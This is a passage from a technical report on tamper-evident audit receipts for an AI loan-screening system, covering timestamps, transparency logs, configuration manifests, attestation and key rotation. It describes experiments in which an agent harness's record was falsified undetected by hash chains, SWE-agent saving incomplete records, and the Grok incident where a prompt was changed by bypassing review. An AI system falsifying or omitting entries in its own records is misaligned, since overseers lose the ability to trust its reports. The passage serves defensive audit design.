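An operator can also rewrite receipts undetected until the next anchor. If the lender anchors the head on the last day of each month, it can alter the receipt of 3 March undetected until 31 March. If it anchors each receipt on issue, it has only seconds to make such a change. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a corresponding limit in 1999, which is that once an intruder controls the machine that writes a log, the log's design can protect only earlier entries, and nothing can guarantee that new ones are true. Bindschaedler and colleagues adopt this limit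 and note that an operator may also delay its anchors on purpose, which nobody will notice unless an outsider watches for them.

The oldest widely used anchor is a timestamp token. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta filed patents on digital timestamping in August 1990, including one for linked certificates. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), published as RFC 3161, defines the format now in general use. The lender sends a digest to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and a serial number, signs the result with a key it uses only for timestamping, and returns it as a token. The authority never sees the receipt, so it learns nothing about the lender's settings.

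The auditor must trust the authority's clock and its key. Adams and colleagues conclude that if a thief obtains the key, nobody can rely on any token signed with it, including those issued before the theft, because the thief can create backdated tokens. They suggest getting tokens from two authorities. They also recommend stamping old tokens again before the authority's key becomes too weak, which matters for records that a lender keeps for ten years.

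A token proves that the receipt existed by the stated time, not that the event happened then. It also doesn't show how early the receipt was made, so a lender could prepare a receipt in January, date it March and have it stamped in March. If that matters, the receipt can include something nobody could have known earlier, such as the digest of a recent block in the Bitcoin ledger.

Tokens stop a lender from rewriting its records in September, but a dishonest lender can prepare two chains on 3 March, one with the threshold change and one without, and obtain tokens for both. In September it shows whichever suits it. The authority cannot expose this, because the standard forbids it to identify the customer in the token, and the auditor has no way to ask for every token the lender ever obtained. If the lender keeps its own tokens, it can also discard the last few along with the newest receipts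 to hide the end of a chain.

OpenTimestamps, a public timestamping scheme, uses Bitcoin instead of the authority's clock. A calendar server collects digests from many users, acknowledges them immediately, and then commits to the whole batch in a Bitcoin transaction. After that, the auditor needs to trust only that nobody can rewrite Bitcoin's history, though Bitcoin's clock is accurate only to within an hour or two. The scheme doesn't prevent a dishonest lender from timestamping two chains.

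The outside timestamp, or anchor, that the Asqav profile requires can be an RFC 3161 token or an OpenTimestamps proof, and the draft recommends using both. The anchor covers both the payload and the signature. The lender must obtain an RFC 3161 token when it issues the receipt, but it has seven days to complete an OpenTimestamps proof and marks the anchor as pending in the meantime. Gomes Marques also lets a lender tell the signing service which anchors it wants for each receipt, such as one of each kind. The receipt does not include that instruction, so an auditor who finds one anchor cannot tell whether the lender asked for two.

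Preparing two versions of a history in advance is harder if the anchors are public and tied to one identity. Bindschaedler and colleagues post numbered chain heads to a public blockchain. If two heads have the same number, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. In a test, they recorded a second version of events from each of ten starting points. Each version was internally consistent, so checking the hash chain alone detected none of them, but comparing them with the posted heads detected all ten.

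At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assume, one anchor costs about $6.90 on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. Anchoring once a day for a year would cost the lender about $2,500 on the first or less than a dollar on the second. They argue that the two sides of a dispute must agree in advance on whom to trust unless they use a public blockchain. Even then, the auditor has to know which account is the lender's, and the lender has to keep the receipts because the blockchain holds only digests. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test the alternatives, and they accept that a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for parties who already agree on one.

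The simplest anchor is a copy of the chain head held by someone other than the lender. The lender could e-mail it to its external auditor every Friday or print it in a newspaper. Anyone who later doubts the chain can compare it with the copy, and has to trust only that the recipient kept the copy and is not helping the lender.

### Transparency logs and witnesses

A custodian that serves thousands of lenders needs a way to prove that it holds one particular receipt without handing over everybody else's. A Merkle tree makes this possible. The custodian computes a digest of every entry, then a digest of each neighbouring pair of digests, then of each pair of those, until one digest remains, which is called the root. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the two operations like this, where || joins two pieces of data:

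```
entry  = SHA-256(0x00 || data)
parent = SHA-256(0x01 || left || right)
```

The different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off a digest inside the tree as an entry.

Suppose the log has eight entries and the lender's receipt is the third. To prove this, the custodian supplies the digest of entry 4, the combined digest of entries 1 and 2, and the combined digest of entries 5 to 8. The auditor computes the receipt's digest, combines it with these three in turn, and checks that the result equals the root. Three digests are enough because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2, and every doubling of the log adds one more. A log of a million entries needs 20 digests, since 2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576. Each SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes, so the proof takes 640 bytes, and for a billion entries it would take 960.

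Laurie and colleagues wrote their specification for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and transparency logs now generally use its design. They describe their tree as essentially the "history tree" that Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach had proposed. A log operator can use the tree to prove that an entry is included, and also that today's tree extends an earlier one without changing it. An auditor who kept the root from March can ask for the second kind of proof, called a consistency proof, in September. For a million entries, it contains at most 21 digests.

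These proofs work only if everyone has the same root. A dishonest log can still show different histories to different people, which is the weakness behind Toraman's warning. Laurie and colleagues therefore tell users to treat each log as a trusted third party. Independent witnesses reduce the problem. Each witness stores the last root it signed, requests a consistency proof from the log, and signs the new root only if the proof succeeds. The log operator can mislead an auditor who requires several witnesses' signatures only by colluding with enough of those witnesses.

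Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, also points out that an inclusion proof shows that a given receipt is in the log, but not that the log returned every receipt that matched a search. If the auditor asks for the lender's receipts from March and gets only ten of the twenty, all ten will still pass the inclusion check. To catch the omission, the auditor can download the whole log and search it, or query several logs to which the lender submitted the same receipts. Logs could also sign a statement that a search result is complete, but Figuera's system does not yet support this.

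| Method | Exposes re-signing | Exposes dropped newest receipts | Whom or what the auditor trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain alone | No | No | The lender |
| Timestamp tokens kept by the lender | Yes, unless the lender stamped two chains | Only if the auditor knows a token was due | The authority's clock and key |
| OpenTimestamps proofs kept by the lender | Yes, with the same exception | Only if the auditor knows a proof was due | Bitcoin's history |
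| Chain head sent to an outsider | Yes | Yes, up to the last head sent | The recipient |
| Transparency log | Yes | Yes, up to the last entry, if the search is complete | The log operator |
| Transparency log with witnesses | Yes | Same as above | That operator and witnesses do not collude |

### Events that nobody recorded

These methods protect only receipts that exist. If the lender raises the threshold on 3 March and never issues a receipt, the chain goes from receipt 2 to the receipt for the next event, and every signature, link and anchor is still valid. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves formally that leaving out an action changes neither the entries that the audited party signed nor any outside checkpoint of them. The proof also implies that the lender cannot use a chain it wrote itself to prove that it changed nothing in March, although one authentic entry in a deployment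 log can disprove that claim.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, demonstrated this on aider, a program that lets a language model edit code. They added a hash chain to the program's own record and then made the program falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it inserted a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. They also found unplanned omissions in SWE-agent, another widely used program of this kind. It saved incomplete records in 19 of 28 runs because it refused some of the model's replies and recorded neither the replies nor the refusals.

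Dai and colleagues had three people read each record, and the majority recognised only 37% of the copies with a single alteration and wrongly suspected 10% of the clean ones. Comparing the program's record with a second one, kept outside the program, worked much better. The second record logged the traffic between the program and the model, and software treated entries found only there as omissions and entries found only in the program's record as fabrications. On one set of runs, for which the researchers had fixed the rules in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records.

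For lifecycle events, the outside record could be the cloud provider's log of new software versions and changed settings, or the invoices of a contractor who reviews decisions. The auditor can also check action receipts. If each loan decision carries a digest of the policy in force and that digest changes between 2 and 4 March, the auditor should expect a receipt for the change. But the lender writes the action receipts as well, so this check mainly catches carelessness. Figuera prefers that the service receiving a request sign the receipt. For the threshold change, the cloud provider would sign a statement that it had received a new setting. Figuera reports that no service had adopted the scheme by May 2026.

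After a deletion, a broken link shows that receipts are missing, and numbering them also shows how many. Numbering doesn't reveal an event that was never given a number. Both the numbers and the chain can go wrong if several programs write at once. For example, two programs may link their receipts to the same predecessor. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a shared record file silently lost 9.66% of its entries with two simultaneous writers and 31.32% with eight. Gomes Marques therefore requires each issuer to add receipts one at a time, and requires activities that must run in parallel to have separate identities, keys and chains.

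The Asqav profile also requires the signing service to report its failures. If the service is unavailable from 08:00 to 11:00 on 3 March, the threshold change at 09:00 gets no receipt. The next receipt the service signs must include a field called "unsigned_gap", which gives the number of events it missed and the start and end of the outage. The count returns to zero only after the service has signed a receipt containing it. The auditor then knows that one event is missing, but not which one, so the lender should also issue a late receipt giving the time the change actually took effect. The count depends on the honesty of whoever runs the service, and it leaves out events that never reached the service.

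Operators can also switch recording off deliberately. The annex to EU Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 (European Commission, 2024) requires logs to include, "where appropriate", the "activation, stopping and pausing of the various logs". It also requires providers to monitor the availability of their logging systems independently of the systems being logged. The regulation covers cloud, data-centre and similar providers, not AI systems as such, so it would bind the lender's cloud provider but probably not the lender. The lender can still adopt the idea by signing one receipt before it stops recording and another when it resumes. A resume receipt with no stop receipt before it then points to a crash or to somebody cutting the power.

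Heartbeats cover the case where nobody signs a stop receipt. Every night the lender's software signs and anchors a short receipt with a digest of the current settings, even if nothing has changed. A missing heartbeat shows an outage. If the digest differs between 2 and 3 March and no receipt lies between them, somebody changed a setting without recording it. Heartbeats also make it much harder to drop the newest receipts, because the auditor expects one every night. Figuera suggests heartbeats only as a possible future remedy for agents that avoid being recorded, and does not specify them. The lender would have to sign 365 of them a year. A dishonest lender could program its heartbeats to report the old threshold, but it would have to do so every night and keep them consistent with its action receipts.

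### When a receipt counts as saved

Some receipts are missing because the computer crashed before saving them to disk. When a program writes a file, the operating system usually holds the data in memory before writing it to disk. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a log that counts an entry as written once the operating system has the data. Such a log survives a crash of the program but may lose its last entries in a power cut.

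In the fast mode of Beshane's prototype, the signed receipt is marked as not yet durable. In the other two modes, the software tells the operating system to force the data to disk and signs a receipt marked durable only after that call succeeds. If a write fails, the software stops accepting requests, because carrying on would leave a gap in its numbering.

Extra threads do not reduce the time spent waiting for the disk, because the software writes one record at a time to keep the records in order, and the extra threads only queue. Beshane measured about 243 requests a second with one, four or eight threads, while the median delay rose from 4 to 16 to 32 milliseconds. Each figure is the median of 20 runs of 1,000 requests on one laptop-class machine, and other disks would give different numbers.

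Beshane's crash tests damage the stored files and then restart the software. If the last record is incomplete, as after an interrupted write, the software discards it and continues. If a complete record is corrupt or a sequence number is missing, the software does not open the log. Opening and checking 100,000 records took 0.67 seconds. The paper reports no test that cut the power, so durability still depends on the disk correctly reporting that it has finished writing. The software would also accept an older backup of the whole log, which would lack the newest receipts, and only an outside anchor would reveal the loss.

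The lender also has to choose whether to save the receipt before or after it applies the change. If it saves the receipt first and the computer crashes before the change is applied, the chain contains a change that never took effect. If it applies the change first and the computer crashes before the receipt is saved, the new threshold may be in force with no receipt. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* handles the same problem with two entries, one before an action starts and one with its result. After a crash, an action with no result gets the entry "outcome unknown", with a warning to check before repeating it. The lender could likewise save one receipt for the intention to raise the threshold and another once the system confirms the new value.

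For a planned change, the software can wait until the first receipt is saved to disk, the custodian has a copy and the timestamp token has arrived. This should normally take a few seconds. In an emergency, such as when the system is wrongly refusing applicants and the signing service is down, the lender should correct the setting at once and sign a late receipt when the service returns.

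## Recording configuration changes

The referral threshold is only one of the settings that determine how the lender's system treats an applicant. The lender has to decide in advance which files and values count as configuration, because software that monitors a fixed list issues no receipt when anything outside it changes.

### What counts as configuration

Ojewale and colleagues propose recording the settings that materially affect a system's behaviour in production, but not every low-level option. The record should let a reviewer see when a configuration change plausibly explains a change in outcomes. In their hypothetical example, a customer complains that a bank's mortgage assistant, introduced months earlier, recommended an unsuitable product. The investigators need to know which model version was live, which prompt templates it used, which customers the release covered and whether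 anybody had applied an emergency fix. In many organisations this information is scattered across deployment logs, configuration files and e-mail threads.

Suppose the lender's system uses a language model to read the letters that accompany each application. Its configuration then has at least nine parts:

| Component | What it controls | What the lender can record |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which trained model reads the letters | Digest of the model file, or the provider's version name |
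| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives with every letter | Digest of the text |
| Sampling settings | How much chance enters the model's choice of words | The values |
| Retrieval index | Which documents the software can look up, such as lending policies | Identifier of a dated snapshot |
| Tool permissions | Which other programs the model may operate | Digest of the list |
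| Guardrail rules | Which inputs and outputs the software blocks | Digest of the rules |
| Decision thresholds | Which applications go to staff | The values |
| Feature flags | Which functions are on, and for whom | Digest of the flag settings |
| Serving software | How the model runs and how scores reach the decision step | Digest of the installed package |

An update to the serving software can change a decision. For example, a new version of a numerical library can move a score from 0.8004 to 0.7998, so that an application that would have gone to staff no longer does. Staff might overlook such an update because it is not supposed to affect decisions. Gomes Marques defines optional fields for the digest of the running program and for a list of the components built into it.

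Tools can also change while keeping their names. The Asqav profile therefore has an optional tool fingerprint, a shortened SHA-256 digest of the tool's name and declared inputs. The fingerprint changes if a credit-bureau lookup adds an input for the applicant's previous address, but not if the bureau changes only how it calculates its answer.

### One digest for the whole configuration

Version 03 of Farley's draft specifies how to reduce a set of policy files to one digest, and the lender can apply the same method to its whole configuration. Its software hashes each file separately and lists the file names and digests in a manifest, sorted by name. (The digests here are invented and shortened.)

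```json
{
  "construction": "example-lender-config-v1",
  "system_id": "loan-screening-1",
  "files": [
    {"name": "feature-flags.json",   "sha256": "41d0...8c2e"},
    {"name": "guardrails.json",      "sha256": "b6a7...03f9"},
    {"name": "model.json",           "sha256": "0e5c...d771"},
    {"name": "retrieval-index.json", "sha256": "92fb...4a10"},
    {"name": "sampling.json",        "sha256": "d3e8...56bc"},
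    {"name": "server-image.txt",     "sha256": "7709...e1a5"},
    {"name": "system-prompt.txt",    "sha256": "ac12...9f84"},
    {"name": "thresholds.json",      "sha256": "5b3d...27c6"},
    {"name": "tools.json",           "sha256": "f840...b09d"}
  ]
}
```

The software then hashes the manifest's canonical form:

```
manifest digest = "sha256:" || SHA-256(canonical form of manifest)
```

Farley forbids joining the files before hashing them. Files containing "ab" and "c" would produce the same joined bytes as files containing "a" and "bc", so someone could move text from one file to the next without changing the digest. A separator between files doesn't fix this, because a file could contain the separator. Sorting the files by name keeps the digest from depending on the order in which the disk lists them.

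The digests from before and after 3 March show an auditor only that something changed. The two manifests show that thresholds.json changed and the other eight files did not. The auditor needs both versions of thresholds.json to see that 0.70 became 0.80. Farley calls a policy digest an "opaque label" if the issuer has not published how to compute it. Farley also describes a bundle of the files' full contents, which an issuer can publish or share privately. A lender would probably share it privately, since publishing its thresholds would help applicants game them.

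Gomes Marques requires operators to retain every policy file that a receipt refers to, but only recommends retaining configuration manifests. Retaining manifests should also be required. A configuration set on 3 March may still govern decisions in December, so a lender that counts the retention period from the day of the change could delete the manifest too early.

A digest can also match a genuine policy that is no longer in force, so Farley tells verifiers to compare a receipt's policy digest with the current policy. But an auditor who in September examines the refusal of 12 March needs the policy that was in force on that date, which the dated configuration receipts identify. Version 03 exempts historical checks from its limit on a receipt's age, but not from the comparison with the current policy.

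### One change, from proposal to rollback

The single receipt the lender signed for 3 March is a minimum. With a separate receipt for each step, an auditor can also check that the lender tested, approved and installed the same configuration.

| Step | Time (UTC) | What the receipt records |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 24 February, 14:10 | staff-0417 asks to raise the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 because of a referral backlog |
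| Tested | 26 February, 16:30 | Digests of the candidate manifest and of the test report |
| Approved | 2 March, 10:05 | staff-0093 approves the candidate manifest, with effect from 09:00 on 3 March |
| Applied | 3 March, 09:00 | The deployment software installs the candidate manifest |
| Confirmed | 3 March, 09:04 | All four servers report the candidate manifest's digest |
| Rolled back | Only if necessary | The earlier manifest returns, with the reason and the approver |

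The receipt for the fourth step contains the following, besides the issuer, key and chain fields:

```json
{
  "type": "example-lender:configuration_applied",
  "system_id": "loan-screening-1",
  "setting": "referral_threshold",
  "value_before": "0.70",
  "value_after": "0.80",
  "approved_by": "staff-0093",
  "approval_receipt": "sha256:7be2...19d4",
  "manifest_before": "sha256:c80f...6a31",
  "manifest_after": "sha256:1f95...d2b8",
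  "effective_at": "2026-03-03T09:00:00Z"
}
```

The digest 1f95...d2b8 also appears in the receipts for the test, the approval and the confirmation. If an engineer had edited the system prompt after the test, the lender would have installed a manifest with a different digest, and the auditor would know that nobody had tested that combination.

The test receipt may matter most to the applicant. Suppose the lender replayed 1,000 January applications with both thresholds. Staff had reviewed 90 of them, and would have reviewed only 28 at 0.80. Among the other 62, staff had accepted 9 that the software alone would have refused. The manager who approved the change had these figures available, and the applicant, with a score of 0.74, is in the group that loses review under the change.

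If the lender returns to 0.70 and restores every file exactly, the manifest digest becomes c80f...6a31 again, so the lender can confirm with a single comparison that the rollback was complete. The rollback does not undo decisions made in the meantime, but the lender can use its effective time to identify which applications to review again.

### Approved and running configurations

The "applied" receipt comes from deployment software, which can detect that it wrote a new file to each server but not that the program making the decisions has loaded it. A confirmation is useful only if that program computes the digest from the values it is using. The lender can also test this directly by passing an artificial score of 0.75 to the decision step on each server, which refers the case under the old threshold but not under the new one.

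Lenders often introduce a change gradually. If the new threshold applied to only a tenth of applications on 12 March, two thresholds were in force that day. Ojewale and colleagues record each change in a rollout's scope as an event. The lender should also use an assignment rule that the auditor can repeat, such as giving the new threshold to application numbers that end in 0. It can also put the manifest digest in each action receipt, since the Asqav profile allows that field on every type of receipt.

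Drift is a difference between the approved and running configurations that nobody decided on. One server may miss an update, or an engineer may edit a file while looking for a fault and forget to change it back. The lender's nightly heartbeat receipts already include a digest of the current settings, so its software can compare that digest with the latest approved one and raise an alarm if they differ. This is most useful for settings that rarely change. If the lender refreshes its retrieval index every hour, a manifest that includes the index will have 24 digests a day, and staff will soon ignore the alarms. It is better to record the index in its own series of receipts.

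In an emergency, the approval may come after the change. The receipts should then record both times, for example an effective time on Saturday night and an approval on Monday morning. A lender that expects such cases can sign a risk waiver beforehand that allows the on-call engineer to change thresholds within stated limits for up to 48 hours. An auditor can then distinguish a permitted emergency fix from an unauthorised change that somebody approved later. If the manager refuses approval on Monday, the next receipt should record a rollback.

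### The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt

In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up alleged violence against white people in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that the change violated its policies and that whoever made it had bypassed the code review for prompts.

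Users noticed the problem, which lasted a few hours. Neowin (2025) reported that xAI did not disclose who was responsible. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reported that xAI also did not explain how the person had gained such access or why nobody noticed at first. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, it also promised further checks on employees' changes and a round-the-clock team to deal with incidents that automated systems miss.

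Fortune (2025) reported a similar incident from February, in which an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation appeared in Grok's prompt. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added it without asking for confirmation. Users found the instruction because they could read the prompt, and xAI removed it.

The useful receipt in May would have come from the software that supplies the prompt to the model, because whoever bypassed the review would also have bypassed any receipt from the review software. The prompt software would have issued a receipt every time it loaded a new text, giving the old and new digests, the account that made the change, and the time. Software could then have looked for an approval of the new digest, found none, and alerted staff within minutes. It could also have blocked the new prompt until someone approved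 it, although an employee with enough access might have switched off that control too.

Such a receipt would also have improved xAI's account. The statement describes the added instruction but doesn't quote it. With a digest of the instruction, anyone could check a text that the company released later. The statement also gives the time in Pacific Standard Time, but California was on daylight time in May, so 3:15 could mean 10:15 or 11:15 UTC.

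Publishing prompts lets outsiders follow the edits, but it does not show that the bot is using the published text. It also does not prevent bad edits. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI reversed further prompt changes after Grok gave racist answers.

### Evidence from the hardware

Each confirmation so far comes from software that the operator controls. Measured boot moves part of the job to a security chip. A computer starts in stages, in which the firmware loads the operating system and the operating system loads the applications. In measured boot, each stage computes the digest of the next before starting it and sends the digest to the chip, which updates a register:

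```
new register = SHA-256(old register || digest of next stage)
```

Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so nobody can remove a measurement without restarting the machine. In remote attestation, an outside verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip signs that number and the register's value with a key that never leaves the chip, and the verifier compares the value with the one the approved software should produce. The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old answer.

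The chip records only what the computer measures. If the lender's program reads its threshold from a database after start-up, the register holds the same value whether the threshold is 0.70 or 0.80, unless the program also measures the threshold.

Gomes Marques provides no field for the result of a remote attestation, but suggests that an operator may include a digest of one in its configuration manifest. The result belongs with the confirmation receipt instead, because the signed answer contains a fresh random number. Including its digest would change the manifest's digest every time, so the lender could no longer compare configurations by their digests. The Asqav profile has an optional field for yes-or-no statements about the environment, such as whether an agent's sandbox is active. A key other than the receipt's own must sign these statements. The profile recommends a hardware key but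 does not require one, so the lender could hold both keys and sign false statements.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. They run only code that Apple has signed and measured, and nobody can add code while a server is running. Apple records the measurements of this code in a public, append-only log. It promises to release each version for inspection within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant software update comes out earlier. Before sending a request, the user's device checks that the server's attested measurements match a release in the log, and it encrypts the request so that only matching servers can read it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announces tools and documentation that let outsiders verify these protections.

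The lender's receipts come after the change, and the system works without them. Apple's servers receive no user data until their software is in the log, so the company cannot run the service without the record. But the log leaves out some configuration, because the user's device sends the prompt, the choice of model and the settings for running it with each request.

Users also have to trust whoever controls the attestation keys. The security consultancy Trail of Bits warned in *PCC* (2024) that users' guarantees were limited because Apple effectively owned those keys. Apple partly addressed this when it extended the service to Google's data centres. According to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026), any component there that an attacker could use to extract user data must have attestations that rest on at least two independent vendors.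 Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in use. But it was still phasing in the full protections during a preview last summer, and it alone decides which software its devices accept.

### Models that another company hosts

Many deployers have no access to the machine that runs the model. Suppose the lender sends its applicants' letters to a language model that another company hosts. That company can retrain the model, tighten its safety filter or move it to different hardware. These changes produce no event in the lender's systems, and the manifest still shows the same model name.

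Providers commonly offer a general model name, which always points to the latest version, and dated names for fixed versions. Requesting a dated name is called pinning. For each answer, the lender can record the name it requested and the name the provider returned, which shows the version the provider claims to have used. The lender can also sign a receipt containing the digest of any change notice and the date the notice arrived. The receipt proves that the lender knew of the change by that date, but the lack of a notice does not prove that nothing changed.

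Ojewale and colleagues suggest a stronger arrangement for companies that do not want to share their logs. The provider publishes a signed pointer to an entry in its own log, with a few non-sensitive details such as the model version and the digest of the model file. The lender could cite that pointer in its own receipts, and an auditor with access to the provider's log could later follow it.

Without the provider's help, the lender can look for changes by sending the same test letters every night and comparing the answers with recorded classifications. Suppose it sends 200 letters. Because the model's wording is partly random, even an unchanged model might classify 1% of them differently on any night, or two on average. If the lender investigates whenever six or more differ, an unchanged model will trigger a false alarm on about six nights a year. An update that raises the rate of differences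 to 5% has a 94% chance of triggering the alarm on its first night. An update that raises it to 2% has only a 21% chance, although repeated nights would add to the evidence. These figures assume that the letters vary independently.

Such tests reveal a change in behaviour but not its cause, and they can miss an update that affects only letters outside the 200 in the test set. The nightly results are still worth recording in receipts. If an applicant blames a silent update for a refusal on 12 March, the lender can use the receipts to show that the model classified the test letters as usual on 11 and 12 March, and that this evidence could not have been prepared in September.

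### When a change is legally significant

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 25, a deployer that makes such a change takes on the provider's duties, so a lender that modifies a screening system it bought could become responsible for the whole system.

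The requirements include human oversight, and a threshold of 0.80 reduces the number of applications that people see. If the provider's assessment covered thresholds up to 0.85, the provider had planned for the change. If the assessment assumed 0.70 throughout, the lender would have to explain why oversight remained adequate. Under Article 43, changes to systems that continue to learn after release are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

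The Act's transitional rule gives lenders another reason to keep manifests. Under Article 111, most high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The lender's system went live in January 2026, so it could be exempt when the duties for credit scoring start in December 2027. A manifest signed and anchored by the lender just before that date would record the design as a baseline for judging later changes.

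US law has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan for a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission. In its 2024 guidance on devices that use AI, the FDA recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the protocol for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks.

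The lender could use the same idea with a signed plan that allows thresholds between 0.60 and 0.85 if the lender first replays 1,000 past applications. Each configuration receipt would cite the plan's digest, and the auditor could check that 0.80 was within the limits and that the replay came before the change.

Gomes Marques proposes a way to find changes that may be substantial. Any edit to the policy file must produce a new policy digest. If two otherwise comparable actions carry different policy digests, the deployer or a regulator may examine the difference as a candidate substantial modification. The rule is easy to automate, but it performs badly on ordinary examples:

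| Change | New policy digest? | Could it be substantial? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake in a comment in the policy file | Yes | No |
| Rename the policy file, with Farley's method | Yes | No |
| Raise a threshold written in the policy file | Yes | Possibly |
| Raise a threshold that the policy file reads from a separate settings file | No | Possibly |
| Replace the model that reads the letters | No | Possibly |
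| Use the same system to screen tenants | No | Yes, if the provider assessed it only for loans |

False alarms take some staff time, but the missed changes are more serious. A lender could raise its threshold or replace its model without changing its policy digest. The digest of the full manifest would change in both cases, and Gomes Marques recommends that manifests include model versions, prompts, retrieval indexes and anything else whose change would be a substantial modification. But to follow that advice, an operator must already know which changes are substantial, which the digests were supposed to help determine.

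The full manifest will produce more false alarms than the policy file, since it covers more files, but the lender can sort them by component. A new model could always go to the compliance officer, while a corrected comment needs only a note. In either case the receipt should include the conclusion, the reason for it and the name of the person who reached it. Neither digest will change if the lender starts using the system on tenants, so whoever approves a new use has to issue that receipt without a prompt from the software.

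## Recording key rotations and compromised keys

Every check on a receipt depends on the issuer's public key. When the lender replaces that key in a planned key rotation, an auditor needs to know which key was valid on which day. If a thief copies the matching private key, the auditor also needs to know which receipts to doubt.

### Signing keys and other keys

The lender holds several keys besides the one that signs receipts. These may include keys that encrypt applicants' letters, identify its web server, and give access to its account with the model provider. The lender should issue a receipt whenever it replaces a key, because someone investigating a leak will ask when the key to the stored letters was last changed. But only a new receipt-signing key changes how an auditor checks the receipts.

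Each key should have one purpose. If the same key signed receipts and identified the web server, a break-in at the server would cast doubt on every receipt. Gomes Marques applies this rule to the signing service, which must sign its own attestations with a dedicated key that belongs to no customer or agent.

Old signing keys and old encryption keys also need different treatment. The lender needs its private key from March to read a letter encrypted that month, unless it has since re-encrypted the letter. An auditor needs only the public key to check a receipt signed in March, so the lender can and should destroy the old private signing key to prevent its theft.

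*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which outsiders can re-run a language model's answer and compare the result byte for byte. An operator runs the model, signs a receipt with one key, and encrypts the request and answer with another. The matching decryption key is stored only as shares on several servers, which release them only to a protected computer that proves it is running approved software. The platform replaces the decryption key on a schedule and after security incidents. Each receipt records the key's working period, called an epoch, and the servers will not reassemble a retired key.

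The refusal limits what a thief can decrypt later, but it also prevents anyone from re-running an old request. EigenAI can accept this because challenges must come within a fixed period, so it needs each key only until the last challenge period ends. A lender whose applicants complain six months later would have to keep its keys longer. The epochs also do not cover the operator's signing key. Alves and colleagues write that every receipt records its epoch, but their table of receipt fields omits it, so a programmer who followed the table would leave it out.

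### The rotation sequence

Suppose the lender plans to replace key A, which signs its receipts, with key B on 17 March 2026. The rotation adds several receipts to the lender's chain, between those for the threshold change and the move to another region.

| Step | What the lender does | Key that signs the receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Generates key pair B on the device that will use it | None yet |
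| Endorse | States that B succeeds A at 08:00 on 17 March | A |
| Accept | States that it holds B and will sign with it | B |
| Publish | Lists both public keys with their dates and sends the list to the custodian | B |
| Retire | Destroys private key A and its backups | B |
| Keep | Stores public key A for as long as it keeps any receipt that A signed | None |

Without A's signature, anyone could generate a key and announce it as the lender's, and without B's, the lender could announce a key it does not hold, through a copying error or by claiming somebody else's. A contributor to the IETF's GNAP mailing list, which discusses how software obtains permission to use online services, also argued that secure rotation requires proof of possession of both keys. The Update Framework, a specification for protecting software updates, likewise requires any new list of its most important keys to be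 signed by enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones.

None of the AI receipt drafts defines fields for a rotation, so the lender has to design its own. The payload of the endorsement could contain the following, besides the usual issuer and chain fields:

```json
{
  "type": "example-lender:key_endorsed",
  "key_purpose": "receipt_signing",
  "algorithm": "Ed25519",
  "current_key_thumbprint": "sha256:e3a8...40cd",
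  "next_key_thumbprint": "sha256:71fc...b6e2",
  "reason": "Scheduled replacement",
  "approved_by": "staff-0093",
  "effective_at": "2026-03-17T08:00:00Z",
  "issued_at": "2026-03-17T07:52:10Z"
}
```

For each thumbprint, the auditor gets the full public key from the lender's published list or from the audit pack (the evidence the lender hands over) and checks that the key's digest matches the thumbprint.

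No receipt should contain the private key, an encrypted backup of it, or a digest of the passphrase that protects the backup. A custodian may keep the receipt for ten years, which gives a dishonest employee there plenty of time to guess the passphrase. The receipt for the "retire" step can record who destroyed the key and the number of backups, but it is weak evidence of destruction because nobody can prove that they kept no copy.

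The acceptance receipt includes the endorsement's digest, so the hash chain continues from one key to the other and B's first signature covers the whole history that A signed.

The lender should not sign its old receipts again with B, even though auditors would then need only one key, because a signature made on 17 March is no evidence of what the lender said on 3 March. Signing again would also break the chain under Farley's linking rule. Under Gomes Marques's rule, the links would remain valid, but the outside timestamps would no longer match because they also cover the signature.

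### Names that change with the key

The drafts disagree about what should happen to the lender's name when its key changes. Farley recommends an identifier consisting of the first 12 characters of the public key in Base58 (an encoding that uses 58 letters and digits). Since the issuer's name must match this identifier, the lender's name would change on 17 March. Software that sorts receipts by issuer would then show the lender as two unrelated companies, and only the rotation receipts would connect them.

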